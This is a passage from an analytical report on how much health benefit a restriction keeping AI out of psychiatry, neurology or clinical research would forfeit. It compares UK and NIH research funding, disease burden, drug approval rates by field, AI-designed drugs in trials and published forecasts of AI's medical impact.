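The British analysis is the clearest source because it classifies every award by disease and by type of research, and divides the money so that none of it is counted twice. For example, a £10,000 award covering two diseases and two types of research becomes four entries of £2,500. The 2022 edition covers 18,023 awards, worth £2.79 billion, from 152 public bodies and charities. It leaves out another £1.38 billion for buildings, training and other support, which analysts could not assign to a disease.

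The table below compares the main fields. Its third column leaves out awards with no particular disease in view.

| Field | Share of all awards | Share of awards for particular diseases | Share of UK DALYs, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 16.8% | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Infection | 15.4% | 20.5% | 4.0% |
| Neurological | 8.9% | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| Mental health | 6.7% | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| Heart, blood and stroke | 7.5% | 9.9% | 13.1% |
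| Respiratory | 2.5% | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| Musculoskeletal | 2.1% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| No particular disease | 24.8% | – | – |

The mental health category includes addiction, and the neurological category includes dementia. Both include research on the healthy mind and brain, which the restriction would presumably also cover. Stroke has its own category, which received £26.5 million, or 0.9% of all awards.

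Neurology and mental health together get 20.7% of the UK research money awarded for specific diseases and cause 22.3% of the disease burden. Neurology gets slightly more than its share of the burden, and mental health gets a little under three-quarters of its share. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration concludes that most diseases get less money than their burden would suggest, but it uses each field's share of all awards, including the quarter that goes to general research. The diseases' shares of the money therefore add up to only 75%, while their shares of the burden add up to 100%. This makes almost every disease look underfunded, so shares of disease-specific money are a fairer comparison.

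The same document also gives a lower burden share for mental health, 11.1%. The higher figure probably counts self-harm under mental health instead of injuries, since it is 1.2 percentage points higher and the injuries share given with it is lower by the same amount.

Whether 15.6% or 21% is the better figure for the middle exclusion depends on how to count general research. The classification has few categories for work that could help with any disease. Dimensions' *What is the background behind the Health Research Classification System (HRCS)?*, a guide from the company whose software classified about half the awards, lists basic science, genetics and ageing as examples of work that ends up in the general category. AI could still do most of this work under the middle exclusion, which would therefore close 15.6% of research to AI. But a general discovery about cells may help people with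 Parkinson's disease only after further research on the brain, which AI could not do. If that were always true, and if general discoveries helped each field in proportion to its own budget, the figure would rise to 21%. Including stroke raises the two figures to 16.5% and 22%.

Mental health's shortfall comes mostly from charities, which provide 68% of the money for cancer research but only 21% for mental health research. The other funders spend about £148 million on each. Without charity money, mental health receives 11.3% of disease-specific funding, close to its share of the disease burden, and neurology receives 12.2%. Donors often give because a relative has died of a disease, which is weak evidence about whether research on it will succeed. The public budget is therefore probably a better guide to expected benefit than the combined one, and it gives psychiatry a larger share.

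Since 2004, mental health's share has risen from 4.3% to 6.7% and neurology's has fallen from 11.6% to 8.9%, leaving their combined share almost unchanged from 15.9%. Much of the recent growth in spending on mental health research has gone to testing treatments and organising services after the pandemic. Both are clinical work, so the broad exclusion would cover them even without its ban on psychiatry.

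### British spending by type of work

| Type of research | Share of all awards |
|---|---|
| Underpinning biology and psychology | 16.3% |
| Causes of disease | 28.2% |
| Prevention | 7.1% |
| Detection and diagnosis | 11.6% |
| Treatment development | 12.0% |
| Treatment evaluation | 11.6% |
| Disease management | 5.1% |
| Health services | 8.1% |

Treatment development here means laboratory and animal work before a treatment is tested in people. Treatment evaluation means tests in people, including drug trials. Disease management covers patients' needs and doctors' decisions, and health services research examines how hospitals and clinics organise care. Evaluation, management and services research all depend on patients and together account for 24.8% of spending, or £693 million. A ban on AI in clinical medicine would cover at least this much research spending.

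It would probably cover more, because some research in the other groups also needs people as subjects. Tests of diagnostic tools, together with studies of their effects and of screening, account for 4.1% of all spending. Attempts to change unhealthy behaviour account for 2.3%, psychological and social research for 2.2%, disease surveillance for 1.6% and the development of psychological treatments for 0.3%. Adding these brings the clinical share to about 35%. This still leaves out geneticists who use patients' records to look for the biological causes of disease, because the analysis groups their work with laboratory research.

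The broad exclusion also covers laboratory research on the brain, but simply adding the brain share to the clinical share would count a trial of an antidepressant twice. The mix of funders allows a rough estimate of the overlap. Government health departments spend 64% of their research money on evaluation, management and services. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main state funder of science, spends 15% on them, and charities spend 12%. Health departments provide 42% of the money for mental health but only 13% of the money for neurology. If each type of funder divides its money in the same way for every disease, about 35% of mental health research and 20% of neurological research is clinical. The overlap is then 4.1% of all spending, and the broad exclusion covers

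15.6% + 24.8% − 4.1% = 36.3%.

With the wider definition of clinical work, and a proportionally larger overlap, the figure is about 45%.

These shares depend on policy as well as scientific promise. In 2004, evaluation, management and services took only 15.3% of the money, while underpinning research took 33.6%, twice its present share. UKRI's *Largest study of UK health research funding released today* reports a similar rise, from 22% to 35%, for research on diagnosis, treatment development and treatment evaluation combined. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration traces the change to a 2006 government review, which recommended spending new money on turning discoveries into treatments. The review may have been right, but an estimate of the health benefit lost to the broad exclusion would have been much lower if based on the 2004 budget, even though the diseases and the basic methods of medicine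 were largely the same.

### American spending

The NIH spent far more than the British funders, with a budget of $47.0 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Most of its money goes through institutes, several of which deal with the mind or brain.

| NIH institute | Budget, 2025 ($ millions) | Share of NIH budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neurological Disorders and Stroke | 2,599 | 5.5% |
| Mental Health | 2,192 | 4.7% |
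| Drug Abuse | 1,663 | 3.5% |
| Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism | 597 | 1.3% |
| Aging | 4,512 | 9.6% |

The mental health and addiction institutes together have 9.5% of the budget. Adding the neurological institute brings the total to 15%, and adding the ageing institute brings it to 25%. The BRAIN Initiative's transfers to the mental health and neurological institutes add only about 0.2 percentage points. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *National Institutes of Health, federal budget authority for R&D and R&D plant* gives nearly the same shares, though it counts only research and facilities and uses preliminary figures.

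The American figure is hard to interpret because the ageing institute funds much research on Alzheimer's disease, which the middle exclusion covers, as well as research on why bodies age, which it doesn't cover. Institute budgets can also change when Congress moves a programme. In 2026 the neurological institute's budget rose by $205 million, or 7.9%, after Congress moved a $90 million programme on motor neuron disease there from the NIH director's office and set aside another $90 million for dementia research.

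Counting grants by subject rather than by institute gives a higher figure. Mesa found that NIH grants in the agency's neuroscience category totaled $10.5 billion in 2024, or 28.4% of its grants to outside researchers, up from 17.3% in 2008. The category includes basic research on healthy nervous systems, and a cautious regulator might ban AI from that research too. If so, the middle exclusion would cover more of American research than the budgets of the mental health, addiction and neurological institutes suggest.

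NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)*, a table published in June 2026, covers spending from 2008 to 2025 and now has 332 categories. The categories overlap because the agency's software reads project descriptions and assigns each project to every category whose definition it matches. If the NIH spent $1 million on a trial of exercise for people who become depressed after a stroke, the project could appear under depression, stroke and clinical research, and adding the three entries would turn $1 million into $3 million. Removing the duplicates would require a list of individual projects.

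Comparisons between years are unreliable too. The NIH changed its method for 2025 to reduce double counting between funding sources, so some apparent cuts are only changes in how it counts. It has recalculated the 2023 and 2024 figures for categories that the change affected by 2% or more. The NIH also doesn't set budgets by category, so the totals show what it funded but are weak evidence of what anyone there thought a disease deserved.

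### Mental health research worldwide

The IAMHRF, an alliance of mental health research funders, used language-processing software to analyse over 75,000 grants from nearly 350 funders in more than 35 countries. It estimated that the world spends about $3.7 billion a year on mental health research, or less than 50 cents per person. Governments provide over 95% of this money. The estimate dates from November 2020 and is the first global baseline, according to the Graham Boeckh Foundation's *International Alliance of Mental Health Research Funders*.

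At that rate, the world spends about $22 on research for each DALY it loses to mental disorders. Most of the money comes from rich countries and is spent there. The American mental health institute's 2025 budget alone equals almost three-fifths of the global estimate. A newer analysis by the alliance, covering a decade, found that this inequality had persisted, according to the Science for Africa Foundation. The choices of a few American and European funders therefore strongly affect any global figure for psychiatry's share of research budgets, and may not suit patients elsewhere.

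### What companies spend in the laboratory and the clinic

Public and charitable budgets cover only about half of British health research. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration estimates that this research cost £10.1 billion in 2022, of which companies carried out £5.0 billion, but no public data show how the companies' spending was divided among diseases. Companies also consider what buyers will pay, so their budgets would be a poorer guide to health benefits in countries that cannot afford new drugs.

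In *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) studied 106 drugs from ten companies and found that the companies spent an average of $1.4 billion for each approved drug, including the cost of drugs that failed. About $430 million of this went on work before human testing and $965 million, or 69%, on clinical trials. If British companies divide their spending in the same way, and public money for infrastructure is divided like the money for projects, clinical work accounts for about 47% of all British health research spending.

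Budget shares indicate the benefit of a research stage less reliably than the benefit of research on a disease. The benefits of research on different diseases add up, so a cure for migraine is worth having even if dementia research fails. The stages of drug development, however, depend on one another, because a new molecule helps patients only after someone has both discovered and tested it.

Suppose, as a simple model, that the output of new drugs is proportional to *L*^0.31 × *C*^0.69, where *L* is the amount of laboratory work and *C* the amount of clinical work. A company that wanted the most drugs for its money would then spend 31% on the laboratory and 69% on trials, as real companies do. If AI doubles the work that each dollar buys at both stages, output doubles. If it does so only in the laboratory, output rises by 24%, so the ban on clinical AI forfeits about three-quarters of the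 gain. If AI instead multiplies the work per dollar by ten, the ban forfeits 88% of the gain, because slow human-run trials increasingly limit the benefit of faster laboratory work.

The loss may be smaller than the model estimates, because better laboratory work could produce drugs that fail less often, and companies would need fewer trials for each success. The record of drug development is better evidence than any budget of how far AI can raise success rates.

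### When spending and burden differ

Funders tend to give more to diseases that cause more harm, but the relationship is loose. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration ranked groups of diseases by research spending and by burden and found a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The Collaboration regards anything above 0.8 as good. *The Relation between Funding by the National Institutes of Health and the Burden of Disease* (Gross, Anderson and Powe, 1999) found a similar correlation of 0.62 between NIH spending and disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) for 29 diseases. Spending had no clear relation to how many people had a disease. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received more than their burden predicted.

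Some mismatches are sensible. Infections cause only 4% of Britain's burden but receive a fifth of its disease-specific funding. But they cause about 17% of the burden worldwide, and British discoveries can help people abroad. Funders also have to prepare for pandemics that haven't happened. A low burden today may even result from past research that still needs upkeep, as with vaccines.

Extra research money could do more good in a field whose share of funding is smaller than its share of the disease burden. If a field's scope for improvement is proportional to its burden, and the value of an extra pound halves whenever spending doubles, an extra pound buys about 1.4 times as much health in British mental health research as in a field where the two shares match. For musculoskeletal research the ratio is 2.7. AI works like an increase in research spending, so under these assumptions psychiatry's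 share of the benefit would be larger than its share of the budget.

Psychiatry could also receive little research money because research in it is hard. Psychiatrists diagnose depression from symptoms, without a blood test or scan to confirm it. A sensible funder might recognise the suffering and still find few proposals likely to succeed. In that case the low budget would be reasonable, and estimating the benefit from AI by psychiatry's share of the disease burden would give too high a figure.

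Past returns help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. MQ, a British charity that funds mental health research, cites an estimate that each £1 of such research returns about 37p a year in health and economic gains. *Medical Research: What's it worth?* (2008), by the Health Economics Research Group and colleagues, put the return on cardiovascular research at 39p. About 30p of each figure was a general allowance for benefits to the wider economy, which leaves health gains of 7p for mental health and 9p for cardiovascular disease. Mental health research was somewhat less productive, but not by enough to suggest it is hopeless. However, these are averages for research done decades ago, and the next discovery may be easier or harder.

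Whether psychiatry is neglected or hard matters more for AI than for ordinary funding. If psychiatry mainly lacks researchers and money, AI could do some of the missing work cheaply. If it lacks good measurements of what goes wrong in the brain, an AI system that analyses existing data will have the same problem, at least until someone collects better data. For the narrow exclusion, British figures on spending and burden suggest a loss of about 7% to 12% of the benefit. The lower figure is psychiatry's share of all awards, which fits the view that psychiatry is hard. The higher figure is its share of the burden, which fits the view that funders have neglected it.

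## Drug development so far and forecasts of what AI will add

British funders give mental health less than its share of the disease burden, either because they neglect it or because its problems are hard. Health economists have debated this kind of question since the 1990s, and many think a disease's burden is a poor guide to how much good more effort would do. The record of drug development gives them some support. Mental disorders cause about 6% of the world's lost health, but psychiatric drugs made up about 3% of the new drugs that American regulators approved between 2013 and 2024. AI could repeat this record or improve on it. If it would improve on it, keeping AI out of psychiatry would lose several times as much health benefit as if it would only repeat it.

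### Burden and benefit

In *Priority setting in health care*, Mooney, Irwig and Leeder argued that health services should set priorities by fairness and marginal cost-effectiveness (the extra health gained from the next dollar spent), not by the size of a disease's burden. Mooney and Wiseman (2000), in *World Health Report 2000*, summarized the common complaint that burden analysis measures problems and not the value of solutions. In *Guest editorial*, published the same year, they added that counting the burden takes up the time of analysts, who are scarce in poor countries. The British economist Alan Williams had already raised the objection against the GBD itself in *Calculating the global burden of disease* (1999).

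Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez, who founded the GBD, responded in *Progress and directions in refining the Global Burden of Disease approach* (2000) that the method should be refined rather than replaced. In *Measuring global health* (2017), they explain that they began the work because people want to know whether human beings are living longer and getting healthier, and nobody had made a comprehensive assessment. That reason has little to do with budgets. In 1993 the World Bank combined the first GBD figures with estimates of what treatments cost and achieve, so even the early users did not rely on burden alone.

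The economists are also right about the restriction, since the health benefit it would forfeit depends on how much AI would add, not on how much people suffer. Suppose two diseases each cause 10 million DALYs a year. With ordinary research, the first has a 20% chance of being completely cured within twenty years and the second a 2% chance, so the expected gains are 2 million and 0.2 million DALYs a year. If AI doubles both chances, it adds another 2 million and 0.2 million. Barring AI from the second disease would forfeit 9% of AI's benefit, although that disease causes half the burden. But if AI adds ten percentage points to each chance, it adds 1 million DALYs a year for each disease, and barring it from the second would forfeit half of its benefit.

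### Approval rates by disease

The closest measure we have of the chance of a cure is the chance that a drug entering human trials reaches patients. Trials have three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in more patients. A regulator then reviews the results.

Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, analysed 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023 for Citeline, a company that sells data on drug pipelines. A drug tested against two diseases counts as two programmes. On average, 47.3% of programmes passed Phase I. Of those that reached each later stage, 28.0% passed Phase II, 55.0% passed Phase III and 91.8% passed regulatory review. Together, these rates give a programme entering Phase I a 6.7% chance of approval. A 2014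 analysis of the same database put that chance at 10.4%.

| Disease area | Chance of approval from Phase I |
|---|---|
| Blood diseases | 19.1% |
| Metabolic diseases | 14.8% |
| Psychiatry | 8.8% |
| Infectious diseases | 8.4% |
| All diseases | 6.7% |
| Heart and circulation | 6.0% |
| Neurology | 5.3% |
| Cancer | 4.7% |
| Respiratory diseases | 4.5% |

Neurology drugs fail more often than average, though less often than cancer drugs. Psychiatric drugs fail less often than average, so the common belief that brain drugs fail unusually often holds only for neurology.

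Psychiatry's high success rate probably reflects caution more than skill. *Characteristics of Trials Preceding FDA Approval of Novel Psychiatric Drugs* lists the 16 new psychiatric drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2013 and 2024. Eleven of them act on serotonin, norepinephrine or dopamine, the chemical messengers that psychiatric drugs have targeted since the 1950s. A company that develops another such drug has a fair chance of approval, but the drug may do little for patients whom the older ones did not help. Chancellor argues that an industry in which every programme was designed to succeed would produce only imitations, and suggests that a falling success rate may be a sign that companies are taking worthwhile risks. He includes Alzheimer's disease among the fields where discouraging rates have put off investors.

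Companies have also won approval for few psychiatric drugs. By its annual counts, the FDA approved about 530 new drugs in those twelve years, and the 16 for psychiatry were about 3% of them. That is half of psychiatry's share of the disease burden and less than half of its share of British research awards. Counting drugs is a crude measure, because a new antidepressant may help millions of people and a drug for a rare cancer only hundreds.

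Adjusting for approval rates hardly changes the estimate from research budgets for the middle exclusion, which covers both psychiatry and neurology. If companies divided their programmes as British funders divide their money, weighting by relative approval rates would raise psychiatry's share from 6.7% of awards to 8.8% (multiplying by 8.8 / 6.7) and lower neurology's from 8.9% to 7.0%. Their combined share would rise from 15.6% to 15.8%.

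### Why brain drugs fail

Researchers usually test a drug in animals first, but animals are poor models of human brain diseases. Researchers can't tell whether a mouse feels guilty or hears voices. Laboratories have often screened for antidepressants by putting a mouse in water and timing how long it struggles before giving up. Existing antidepressants make mice struggle for longer, so the test tends to pick out drugs that resemble them. Mice bred to develop the protein deposits of Alzheimer's disease typically lose far fewer brain cells than patients do. A drug can therefore clear the deposits and improve a mouse's memory but be unable to help a person whose brain cells are dying.

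*Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* traced 281 treatments for at least ten years after their first animal experiment. Half had reached some kind of human study, but only 5% had won approval. None of the 16 treatments for mental disorders had been approved, which proves little, because a true approval rate of 5% would still give a 44% chance of no approvals among 16. Only 1% of the 166 treatments for circulatory diseases, a group that includes stroke, had won approval, and the larger sample makes this stronger evidence.

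Drugs for the brain also have to reach it, and the cells lining the brain's blood vessels are joined so tightly that they keep most molecules out. The consultancy L.E.K. lists this blood-brain barrier as an obstacle alongside poor laboratory models and the difficulty of working out which of the many changes in a diseased brain cause the illness. Getting a molecule across the barrier is a chemistry problem that an AI system could work on without knowing anything about people, but the middle exclusion would still forbid this work if the drug was meant for a neurological disease.

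The lack of a blood test for depression weakens trials as well as diagnosis. Suppose that what doctors call depression is four equally common illnesses, and that a drug improves one of them by 8 points on a rating scale but does nothing for the others. In a trial of mixed patients, the average benefit is only 2 points. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the company needs 16 times as many patients as it would if it could enrol only those with the illness the drug treats. Oncologists can often identify the patients a drug is likely to help by testing their tumours for a mutation.

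The placebo response also makes it hard to show that a depression drug works, because the drug has to produce more improvement than placebo does. People join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many would improve in any case. They also get regular attention from staff and hope that the treatment will work. Of the 28 efficacy trials behind the three drugs that the FDA approved as ordinary treatments for major depression between 2013 and 2024, only 12 were positive. Gepirone took 17.7 years of clinical testing and succeeded in two of twelve trials. A drug with no effect would have less than a 4% chance of producing two or more favourable results in twelve trials, so gepirone probably has some effect, but its benefit is either small or very hard to measure.

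Many trials are too small to find a modest benefit. *Design, reporting, and research focus of neurology and psychiatry drug trials (2020–2023)* (Doneva, Sick and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,609 registered trials, which go back to 2000 despite the dates in the title. More than half took place at a single site, and 36% enrolled between 11 and 50 people. A typical antidepressant beats placebo by about 0.3 standard deviations. A trial with 25 patients in each group would detect a benefit of that size less than a fifth of the time, and detecting it four times out of five would take about 350 patients in all. Only half of the trials completed after 2007 reported their results in the registry, so later researchers cannot learn much from the failures.

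### Recent successes

Some drugs have nevertheless succeeded, including in areas where companies had failed for decades. Lecanemab is an antibody that removes amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In a trial that van Dyck and colleagues reported in 2023, 1,795 people with early disease received lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, the placebo group declined by 1.66 points and the lecanemab group by 1.21, or 27% less. At the placebo group's rate of decline, that difference amounts to a delay of about five months. About one in eight patients on the drug had swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms.

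Doctors disagree about whether patients or their families would notice a difference of 0.45 points. BioWorld reported in 2026 that a new review of the trials was likely to intensify the dispute over anti-amyloid drugs. Even on the favourable view, lecanemab removes only a small part of the burden of dementia, and it is more useful as evidence that the disease responds to treatment at all.

The schizophrenia drug xanomeline-trospium, which the FDA approved in September 2024, is more encouraging. IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* describes it as the first new mechanism for schizophrenia in over 30 years. Earlier drugs block dopamine, whereas xanomeline stimulates muscarinic receptors, which respond to a different messenger, acetylcholine. Kaul and colleagues tested the combination against placebo in 252 patients for five weeks. On a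 scale from 30 to 210, symptoms fell by 21.2 points with the drug and 11.6 with placebo. The improvement with placebo was more than half as large as with the drug, but the 9.6-point difference is a substantial benefit.

In the 1990s Eli Lilly tested xanomeline for Alzheimer's disease, and doctors noticed that patients had fewer hallucinations and delusions. But the side effects, mostly in the gut, were too unpleasant for practical use. Years later another company solved this with ordinary pharmacology by adding trospium, which blocks the receptors xanomeline activates but hardly enters the brain, so it suppresses the side effects elsewhere in the body. An AI system confined to molecules might have found the combination, but it would have lacked the observations of patients that pointed to schizophrenia as the illness to treat. Success with one drug also doesn't guarantee that the next drug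 with a similar mechanism will work. AbbVie's emraclidine, which acts on one of the same receptors, failed two Phase II trials within weeks of the combination's approval.

Brexanolone and zuranolone, two drugs for depression after childbirth, succeeded in all five of their efficacy trials, a far better record than that of depression drugs in general. Both act on receptors for the neurotransmitter GABA, and their patients share a recent and drastic hormonal change. The results may be better because the patients all had the same illness.

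### Two readings of a poor record

The past failures may mean that discovery has little to offer in these fields, at least for now, so excluding AI from them would lose little. Or they may mean that human researchers have been stuck, and that a different kind of intelligence would add most where they have made the least progress. In cardiology, by contrast, doctors already have good drugs, and AI may only improve on them slightly.

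Given the approval rates, if AI doubles the success rate everywhere, it adds 19 approvals per 100 programmes in blood diseases, 9 in psychiatry and 5 in neurology. If it instead rescues one in ten of the programmes that now fail, it adds 8 in blood diseases and 9 in each of the other two. Neurology's gain per programme is about a quarter of the gain in blood diseases on the first reading, but slightly larger than the gain in blood diseases on the second.

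Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on why drugs fail. AI is already good at designing molecules that are safe, stable and absorbed well, so it should help when the molecule is the problem. If a drug fails because the theory of the disease was wrong, a better molecule aimed at the same target will fail too. AI can then help only by finding better targets, which may require measurements from living brains that no one has collected yet. Noisy trials are also a problem. The most useful AI for them would probably predict which patients will respond to a placebo, but that is the kind of human model the restriction is meant to prevent.

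The best test would be to follow brain drugs with AI-chosen targets through Phase II, where most ideas about disease are first seriously tested. If 40% of them passed, compared with the general rate of 28%, researchers would need results from about 115 programmes to be reasonably sure that the difference was real. A quicker approach is to sort past failures by cause. AI's prospects are good if most of the drugs never reached their target in the brain, but if they reached it and patients did not improve, the prospects depend on biology that nobody yet understands.

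### AI-designed drugs in trials

So far AI has made the early stages of drug discovery faster without clearly making drugs more effective. *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, Haque and Sai-Palm's industry survey for a 2026 cancer conference, found that 63 companies had put 117 AI-enabled treatments into human trials by December 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), which reports the survey's results. Sixty of the treatments had completed Phase I and only eight had completed Phase II. As of October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). IntuitionLabs is a consultancy that sells advice on AI to drug companies, and no official register exists to check such counts against.

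AI-discovered drugs target cancer more than any other disease. An earlier survey by Jayatunga and colleagues, summarised in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, found 75 AI-discovered compounds that had entered trials since 2015, and about half of the studies were in cancer. Public and charitable funders in Britain spend only 22% of their disease-specific research money on cancer, so AI companies have concentrated on it far more. Seven of the eleven named drugs in IntuitionLabs' table of leading candidates treat cancer, and none treats a mental or neurological disease. *Computer-aided drug discovery* attributes this focus on cancer to the plentiful data on kinases, a family of proteins that many cancer drugs block, and warns against concluding that AI inherently works better for cancer. If that is right, the present mix of drugs reflects where data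 were plentiful in about 2020, and psychiatry could catch up once it has comparable data.

Several AI drugs for the brain have reached patients, with discouraging results. DSP-1181, which Exscientia designed with the Japanese company Sumitomo for obsessive-compulsive disorder, entered trials in January 2020 and was arguably the first AI-designed drug to do so. Designing it took less than a year, compared with the usual four or five. Sumitomo dropped the drug after Phase I because it did not meet the study's criteria. AI had sped up the chemistry, but the drug was based on an old idea about the illness, since it stimulates the same serotonin receptor as gepirone.

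Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for motor neuron disease, but a blood marker rose when the company had expected it to fall. Recursion tested REC-994 against clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain. The clusters shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo, but in 2025 the company dropped the drug while cutting back its pipeline. We can learn very little about AI from three failures, because most drugs fail. Even if AI had tripled the normal chance of approval in psychiatry and neurology, there would still be about a 50% chance of all three failing.

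Across all diseases, the early results are better in Phase I than in Phase II. Jayatunga and colleagues counted 21 successes among 24 compounds in Phase I and 4 among 10 in Phase II. With only ten compounds, the true Phase II rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives a newer comparison restricted to small companies. AI-enabled programmes had a 75% success rate in Phase I, well above that of similar programmes without AI, but the two groups had about the same success rate in Phase II. Too few AI-enabled programmes had finished Phase III to analyse.

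If AI raised the Phase I rate from Citeline's average of 47.3% to 75% and changed nothing else, the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. That gain would be large, but part of it may not be real. Chancellor found that the average Phase I rate was above 75% in 2006–08 and later fell below 40%, largely because companies began looking for signs of effectiveness early and abandoning weak drugs sooner. A high Phase I rate can therefore mean that a company is less willing to abandon weak drugs. Roland replies that those drugs would then fail in Phase II, and the AI programmes did not fail there more often than others. The sceptics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* argue that the Phase I rate is high because most AI programmes aim at well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. If so, AI would bring a smaller gain in psychiatry,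 where little of the biology is well understood.

The most closely watched of these drugs is rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine (2026) says that AI identified its target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. In a 12-week Phase IIa trial in China, 71 patients took either a placebo or rentosertib at 30 milligrams once a day, 30 twice a day or 60 once a day. The amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group. Each group had only about 18 people, and the uncertainty interval for the 98.4-millilitre rise ran from 11 to 186. Only 67% of the patients on 60 milligrams once a day completed treatment, compared with 88% on placebo, and seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems.

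Insilico dosed the first patient in the Phase III trial in September 2026. The trial will compare rentosertib with placebo for 52 weeks in 320 patients, so it should provide much clearer evidence. It is one of the few late-stage tests of an AI-discovered target. GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate:Biomedicines engineered with AI, entered Phase III nine months earlier. If rentosertib succeeds, that would be good evidence that AI can find new causes of disease in the lung, where doctors can measure breathing directly and take tissue samples, but weaker evidence that it can do the same for schizophrenia.

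Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Clinical Research News (*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, 2026) that the company needs 9 to 18 months to find a drug candidate, after which "you're moving with the speed of traffic." According to a paper from the company's own trial, AI-discovered drugs have failed Phase II about as often as others. Such statements deserve more trust than a company's promises because they make its product look less impressive.

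### What forecasters promise

The most detailed optimistic forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Dario Amodei published in October 2024. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI models, so he has a large financial interest in the answer. But he trained as a biophysicist and studied neurons, and he gives reasons for his forecast. He predicts that sufficiently powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Infectious diseases would become almost entirely preventable or treatable, cancer deaths would fall by 95% or more, and the human lifespan might double.

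One of the essay's two health chapters covers neuroscience and mental health. Amodei expects AI to cure or greatly improve most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress. He describes four routes: ordinary molecular biology, better tools for measuring and influencing neurons, theories of the brain informed by research on artificial networks, and behavioural help such as an AI coach. The coach would need a detailed model of humans, but much of the molecular biology would not. Amodei discusses Alzheimer's disease in the other health chapter, with cancer and infections, because he thinks its causes are the kind of problem better biological tools can solve.

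It is too early to say whether the forecast was right. Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin when AI surpasses Nobel prize winners in most fields, which he wrote could happen as early as 2026, so even the fastest version would not be due until 2031. He borrows the economists' way of thinking to ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much more a smarter researcher achieves when experiments are slow, data are missing and regulators need time. He expects these limits to slow AI down at first and then to matter less as AI finds ways around them. The drugs now in trials come from much weaker and narrower systems than the essay describes, so their ordinary Phase II results don't refute the forecast, but they don't support its timetable either.

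Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of all disease might be within reach in about a decade. IntuitionLabs notes that he first expected Isomorphic's drugs to enter trials by the end of 2025, and later by the end of 2026. By July 2026 Isomorphic had raised $2.1 billion in a single funding round but had not named a drug candidate. Its programmes concentrate on cancer and immunology and largely leave out brain disorders.

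Estimates in money are less useful for dividing the benefit between diseases. The consultancy McKinsey puts the value of AI to the pharmaceutical industry at over $100 billion a year. That figure includes savings in marketing and operations, and it measures companies' gains, which can differ greatly from patients' gains in health. A migraine drug sold in rich countries could add more to the figure than a drug that prevented far more illness in poor ones.

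The economists' objection matters less under more optimistic forecasts. Burden is a poor guide to benefit when extra effort removes only a small and uneven part of each disease, but if AI eventually cured nearly everything, the benefit in each field would be close to its whole burden. The narrow exclusion would then forfeit 6% to 8.5% of the benefit, and the middle exclusion, with stroke included, would forfeit 18% or 19%. If AI instead continues for a decade as it has begun, speeding up the chemistry of drugs mostly for cancer, psychiatry's share of the benefit from new drugs would be closer to its 3% share of recent approvals.

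## Benefits that cross the line between brain and body

The estimates so far assume that progress against a disease comes from research in the field that treats it, but blood pressure drugs prevent strokes, and quitting smoking helps prevent lung cancer. AI could therefore reduce some of the burden of brain diseases without studying the brain, so the restriction would lose less health benefit than the burden figures alone would imply. AI would also have trouble reducing some of the burden of cancer and heart disease without knowing how people behave, which would make the loss larger. These two effects are probably about the same size under the middle exclusion, but the second could be much larger under the narrow exclusion.

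### Brain diseases with causes in the body

GBD researchers estimate how much of a disease comes from a risk factor by comparing the disease's present burden with the burden if everyone had the safest exposure theoretically possible. For smoking, that means no smoking. They divide the difference by the present burden to get the attributable fraction.

Suppose 300 of a town's 1,000 people have high blood pressure. Over ten years 3% of them have a stroke, compared with 1% of the other 700, so the town has 9 + 7 = 16 strokes. If everyone had normal blood pressure, the town would have 10. High blood pressure therefore accounts for 6 of the 16, an attributable fraction of 37.5%.

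The shares of stroke burden due to different risks can't be added together, because one stroke can have several causes. According to *Global, regional, and national burden of disorders affecting the nervous system, 1990–2021*, high blood pressure accounts for 57.3% of stroke DALYs worldwide, fine particles in outdoor air for 16.7% and smoke inside homes for 11.3%. If these three risks act independently, removing them all would leave 0.427 × 0.833 × 0.887 = 0.316 of the burden and so prevent 68% of it, rather than the 85% given by adding them. The paper estimates that all 18 stroke risks it examined together account for 84.2% of stroke DALYs. That share of the 157 million DALYs stroke caused in 2023 is 132 million, a quarter of everything the middle exclusion covers.

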